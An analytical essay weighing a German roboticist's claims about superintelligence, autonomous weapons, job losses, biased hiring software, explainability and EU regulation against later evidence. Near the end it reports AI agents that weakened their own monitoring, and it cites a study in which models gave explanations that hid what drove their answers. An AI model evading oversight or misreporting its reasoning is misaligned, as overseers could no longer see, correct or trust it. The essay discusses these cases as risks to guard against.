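Even if Eberl is right that superintelligence is unlikely, it may still deserve precautions. In a 2015 German discussion paper, Adriano Mannino, Thomas Metzinger and four co-authors argued that a sufficiently terrible catastrophe is worth guarding against even at a low probability. For instance, a 1% chance of an event that kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused.

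This reasoning is much more persuasive when the chance of harm is one in a hundred than when it is one in a billion. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance could seem to justify almost any precaution, taking effort away from other problems. Eberl, who wanted people to worry more about weapons and jobs, might well raise that objection. But he gives no probability, and "wohl eher" would be an odd way to describe one in a billion. Some precautions would also be worthwhile without a superintelligence. Mannino and his co-authors wanted the law to make AI manufacturers invest more in safety and reliability, which would improve ordinary systems too.

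The Fukushima disaster shows what can happen when people treat an unlikely danger as if it were not real. In 2008, engineers at the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The company considered this unrealistic and put off building better defences, and such a wave hit the plant three years later.

### How near is it?

Sceptics can point to a long history of overconfidence. In 1957 the future Nobel laureate Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In the 1960s the engineers who built Shakey, the first mobile robot with some autonomy, dreamed of an electronic butler. At Shakey's 50th birthday celebration in 2015, one of them, Peter Hart, admitted they had achieved less than they had hoped. But Eberl also notes that experts have underestimated progress. A few months before AlphaGo beat Lee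 Sedol in March 2016, they did not expect such a victory before 2025.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a stronger reason for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers can be checked and open-ended ones. This is probably because a computer can check a proof or run a program at once, so a model can practise millions of times with reliable feedback, whereas a school reform takes years to show results and people will still disagree about whether it worked. Kapoor and his co-authors expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities.

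This argument is better than Eberl's because it concerns what machines can learn to do and how soon society will use it. It also doesn't imply that AI will be safe. All three urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

The founders of DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo Zero, expect faster progress. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

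Both men have spent their careers trying to build such a system, and their employer, Google, profits when people believe in it. Legg's forecast at least predates the current boom, since he already gave about even odds for 2028 in 2011. Neither forecast is about superintelligence, however. A machine that matches people at cognitive work would still have to improve a great deal to become what Bostrom fears, and Kapoor and his co-authors give reasons why that might take a long time. Even so, a leading developer gives better than even odds of a machine with general abilities within about a year, so superintelligence is now a subject for forecasting as well as fiction.

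### "Never" and "not yet"

Eberl has claimed both that there are things highly intelligent machines can never do and that such machines are far off. In his 2016 book he wrote that a machine equal to human intelligence was "noch lange nicht in Sicht" (not in sight for a long time yet). His evidence was a contest based on the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a program and has to tell them apart. The best program of 2015 posed as Rose, a 30-year-old security consultant, but the jury exposed it within minutes because it repeated itself and couldn't answer simple everyday questions. Language models have since passed this test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was instructed to play a particular character.

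In his 2018 essay, Eberl claims that machines will be denied human-like emotional and social intelligence. A TUM profile from the same year has a milder version, that these abilities and common sense will remain human "for a long time to come". That wording is the university's paraphrase, so the difference may not come from Eberl.

In 2020 he wrote that machines able to surpass people in all fields were "bei weitem nicht in Sicht" (nowhere near in sight). He expected computers to match the brain's raw computing power by about 2040 but to remain far behind it in energy use, efficient learning and practical intelligence. This sounds more cautious than "science fiction", but it closely resembles what he wrote in 2016, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

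In 2020 he also asked whether AI needs embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts in the world. He left open whether a machine would have to be in a robot with sight, hearing and touch, and accompany people like a small child, before it could form its own model of the world. This is compatible with his 2018 argument, which was about a *biological* body, because a robot may learn from touching a hot stove without feeling pain.

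There is little on record from Eberl after the release of ChatGPT. In the TÜV NORD interview of July 2023, he praised smart machines as a help with the world's crises. He later gave a talk on robots, which Rausgegangen's *Der neue Boom* announced under the motto "AI gets a body". The organiser, not Eberl, called ChatGPT "just the beginning" and said that "large behavioral models" were setting off a boom in robotics. Such models learn physical actions in roughly the way language models learn text. The organiser also described robots that can grasp objects, turn spoken commands into actions and act without endangering anyone, and said Eberl would also explain the remaining hurdles.

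Robots of this kind could help answer the question he left open in 2020, but they would not affect his 2018 argument, because they do not grow up or go hungry either. Neither the interview nor the announcement mentions superintelligence, so it is unclear whether Eberl still holds the view he expressed in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

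## Autonomous weapons, jobs and the rules he wants for machines

The two dangers Eberl took most seriously in 2018 were combat robots and lost jobs. Both depend partly on how much people let machines decide for themselves. He describes the relationship between people and machines in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

### Butlers and colleagues

In one description, smart machines are "perfect butlers" that tidy, cook, shop and drive. People remain the "Lenker und Denker" (those who steer and think), who plan, decide, settle conflicts and take responsibility for quality and safety. The phrase plays on "Dichter und Denker" (poets and thinkers), an old German name for the Germans.

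In the other, people and smart machines form a "community" that will soon seem as natural as smartphones. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist in Osaka whose work features in the 2016 book, speaks of a "Robot Society". Eberl saw a small example north of Tokyo, where the company Glory had 18 two-armed robots assembling parts for cash machines next to human workers. Each robot had a name and joined in the morning exercises. To Eberl, the scene symbolized how people and robots might live together, he hoped in harmony.

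Unlike a butler, who takes orders, members of a community usually have some say in it. The robots at Glory had no say and swung their arms because someone had programmed them to. Talking about them as colleagues does little harm as long as people know they are programmed. According to TUM, Eberl's own robot once said it had a sore throat, and he understood that a motor in its neck had run hot. A nursing-home resident might not understand such a remark that way, and might trust or pity a machine for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

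The amount of control people keep also varies widely. With the factory robots Eberl describes, a worker chooses the movement in advance by guiding the arm through it. The robot then repeats the movement, stopping within a fraction of a second if it is about to injure someone. Eberl's book also quotes the robotics pioneer Rolf Pfeifer, who counts stock-exchange trading programs among the intelligent systems already in use. People set a strategy and some limits for these programs, which then make the trades. In August 2012 a faulty program at the American firm Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it, and the firm lost some 440 million dollars even though its managers were formally in charge the whole time.

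To steer a machine, people need to see what it is doing, have time to react and be able to stop it. Eberl expects new machines to plan and act without detailed programming, and the more they do so, the harder these conditions are to meet. In the last chapter of his 2016 book, he promises that machines will determine our world "aber nicht uns" (but not us). That distinction is hard to maintain, because a machine that decides who gets a loan or a job interview determines a good deal about the applicant.

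### Could a ban on combat robots work?

Autonomous weapons break Eberl's rule that people should make the decisions, and they break it where it matters most, because they select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. He says only a worldwide ban can solve the problem, and that the world has already achieved such bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in space.

Both precedents are weaker than he suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments began to grasp the programme's extent only when a leading scientist defected in 1989. Most states have probably kept to the ban because armies have little use for germs, which act slowly and can infect their own troops.

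The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Few countries could have done so, and others can observe their rocket launches. The two superpowers gave up little, because their ground-based missiles could reach the same targets. Even so, the United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

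Combat robots are easier to make than an orbiting bomb and at least as hard to inspect as a germ laboratory. A small drone needs a soldier to fly it into a tank by radio, but with a camera, a cheap processor and image-recognition software it can find and hit the tank on its own. The remote-controlled and autonomous versions may look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other, so an inspector who searched a depot would learn very little. Most of the parts are sold openly. Civilian and military robotics also share much of their technology. Seven teams at the California robot contest used versions of Atlas, a robot from Boston Dynamics, which began by developing technology for the US military. Eberl saw both toy robots and an autonomous military scout vehicle in the exhibition outside.

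Armies also want autonomous weapons much more than they want biological ones. Jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, so both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones whose software steers the final stretch to a target the pilot has picked. Letting the software pick the target too would be a small technical step.

A narrower rule might be more realistic. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that attack people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limiting where and for how long armies may use the rest. Warships could keep the guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. Cheating would still be easy, but after an attack investigators could at least ask who had authorised it.

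States have not agreed on either kind of rule. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate it within a year. After an all-night session, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. These details come from the Guardian's reporting, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

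*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to the United States as well as Russia. Both countries are big arms producers, so a ban without them would leave much of the danger in place.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, since nobody decides to kill the particular person who steps on it. More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on combat robots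 would probably restrain many armies in peacetime, but it would not be the worldwide ban that Eberl considers the only solution.

### Whose work did the machines take?

In his 2016 book, Eberl cited a University of Oxford study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that nearly half of American jobs were at risk within about 20 years, and he said it was doubtful that as many new ones would appear. Frey and Osborne had experts judge whether machines could do 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702. Their method treats everyone in an occupation alike. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and two colleagues looked instead at the tasks individual workers perform and found only 9% of American jobs at high risk, because most people also do things that are hard to automate.

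By 2018 Eberl was closer to the second view. He wrote that nearly all jobs would change considerably but not necessarily disappear. He had also become more hopeful about new jobs, pointing out that there were hardly any software developers in the early 1980s and more than 20 million by 2018. He expected machines to do the simpler work and leave the more complex work to people. Machines would take over routine office work from bookkeepers, tax advisers, logistics staff and financial analysts, and he said much the same of cleaners, warehouse workers and drivers of lorries, buses and taxis. He thought researchers, designers, artists, carers, teachers and managers would notice little change.

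Designers have turned out to be more exposed than Eberl thought. In TUM's 2018 profile, he named developers, designers and marketing people among those who would still be needed. Goldman Sachs sees AI weighing on jobs in graphic design, marketing, customer service and parts of the technology industry, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Employers still need the people Eberl named, but perhaps fewer of them. Customer service fits his forecast better, since much of the work is finding and passing on information.

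AI's overall effect on jobs is small so far. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while American employers dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. The count is rough because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may leave posts unfilled, which layoff figures don't capture. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied. That supports Eberl's point about new work, though a dismissed illustrator is unlikely to take one of these construction jobs.

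Young people seem to be worst affected. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In 2025, they had found a marked fall in employment among young software developers, the occupation Eberl used to show that technology creates jobs. AI may not be the only cause. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

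Eberl sorted jobs by how simple or complex they are for people, although he cites the saying that what people find hard is easy for computers. A better guide would have been whether the work reaches the machine as text, pictures or code, as it does in illustration and programming but not in cleaning a hotel bathroom. His forecast for carers has held up, since their work combines physical skill with personal contact. His forecast for driving should eventually prove right, but driverless taxis still serve only a limited number of cities.

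The gap for young workers is also a problem for his division of labour. People usually learn to judge complex cases by working on simple ones. A tax adviser who has never prepared an ordinary return will struggle to notice when a program gets one wrong. If firms give the simple work to machines and stop hiring beginners, they save money now but may lack competent "Lenker und Denker" in 15 years.

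### Bad teachers

Eberl's 2018 example of a machine with bad teachers was Tay, Microsoft's racist chatbot. In 2020 he added a program that Amazon developed to pick the best job applicants. Amazon had hired far more men than women, and the program learned to rate women's applications lower. Reuters, which revealed the case in 2018, reported that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon corrected for such words but could not be sure the program would not find other clues to an applicant's sex, and abandoned the project.

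"Teacher" means something different in each case. Strangers set out to corrupt Tay, and Microsoft let them. At Amazon, nobody meant to teach the program anything about women. It learned from the company's own records, and the developers mistakenly treated past hiring as a model of good hiring. Better teachers would not have been enough, because someone also had to test the program on equally qualified men and women before relying on it.

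### Tracing a recommendation to its sources

Eberl admired IBM's Watson partly because it could name the sources for its recommendations on request. He wrote that doctors could not use such a system without knowing what its recommendations were based on. With an ordinary neural network, it is hard to tell which training examples led to the result. He also describes a test in which Watson was asked whether violent video games should be banned for young people. It searched four million Wikipedia articles, selected the ten most relevant and produced three arguments on each side within seconds.

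Finding sources for an argument is easier than showing what a recommendation is based on. In 2017 the medical news site STAT reported that the version of Watson for cancer treatment depended on training by doctors at one New York hospital, who had specified how to treat particular kinds of patient. Watson displayed published studies next to its advice, but the advice came from those doctors' preferences, which a physician in another country could not discover by reading the studies.

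Language models' explanations of their own answers have a similar problem. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave two models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Links to sources still help readers check whether a claim is true. But they are not enough to show how the system arrived at the claim, which Eberl wanted users to know.

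### Who decides, who checks and who pays?

In 2020 Eberl listed ethical questions still to be settled, including which decisions machines should be allowed to make. The European Union answered part of that question in its AI Act of 2024. The act bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as the American company Clearview AI did, which Eberl had mentioned as one of the less welcome developments. It also bans most software that infers employees' emotions at work. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices in the way Eberl considered valuable, but not those of its staff.

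The act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including hiring software. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary training and authority. These requirements are more exact than Eberl's account of what a "Lenker" needs. The duties were due to apply to hiring software from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt, so the act does not cover combat robots.

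Eberl does not say who should check that a machine is safe. For most high-risk software, the act lets manufacturers assess their own products, which is cheap and quick but relies on the judgment of companies that want to sell them.

He does not say who should pay for damage either. New EU product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If a defective household robot injures someone, the victim can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed job. A woman rejected by a program like Amazon's would therefore have to sue the employer for discrimination, and she would first have to find out that the program had treated her differently.

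The hardest case is a machine that works against its instructions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. A stop button is of little use if the supervisor can't see that anything is wrong. It is also unclear who should be held responsible if such an agent causes damage: the user who gave an ordinary instruction, the company that gave the agent access to its systems, or the developer that trained it.

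Developers can reduce the danger by running the monitoring on separate systems that the agent has no permission to change, and by letting outsiders try to get around it. Eberl expects AI to create new occupations, including making sure that smart machines run safely and reliably. People in that job will also need the authority to halt a product their employer wants to sell.
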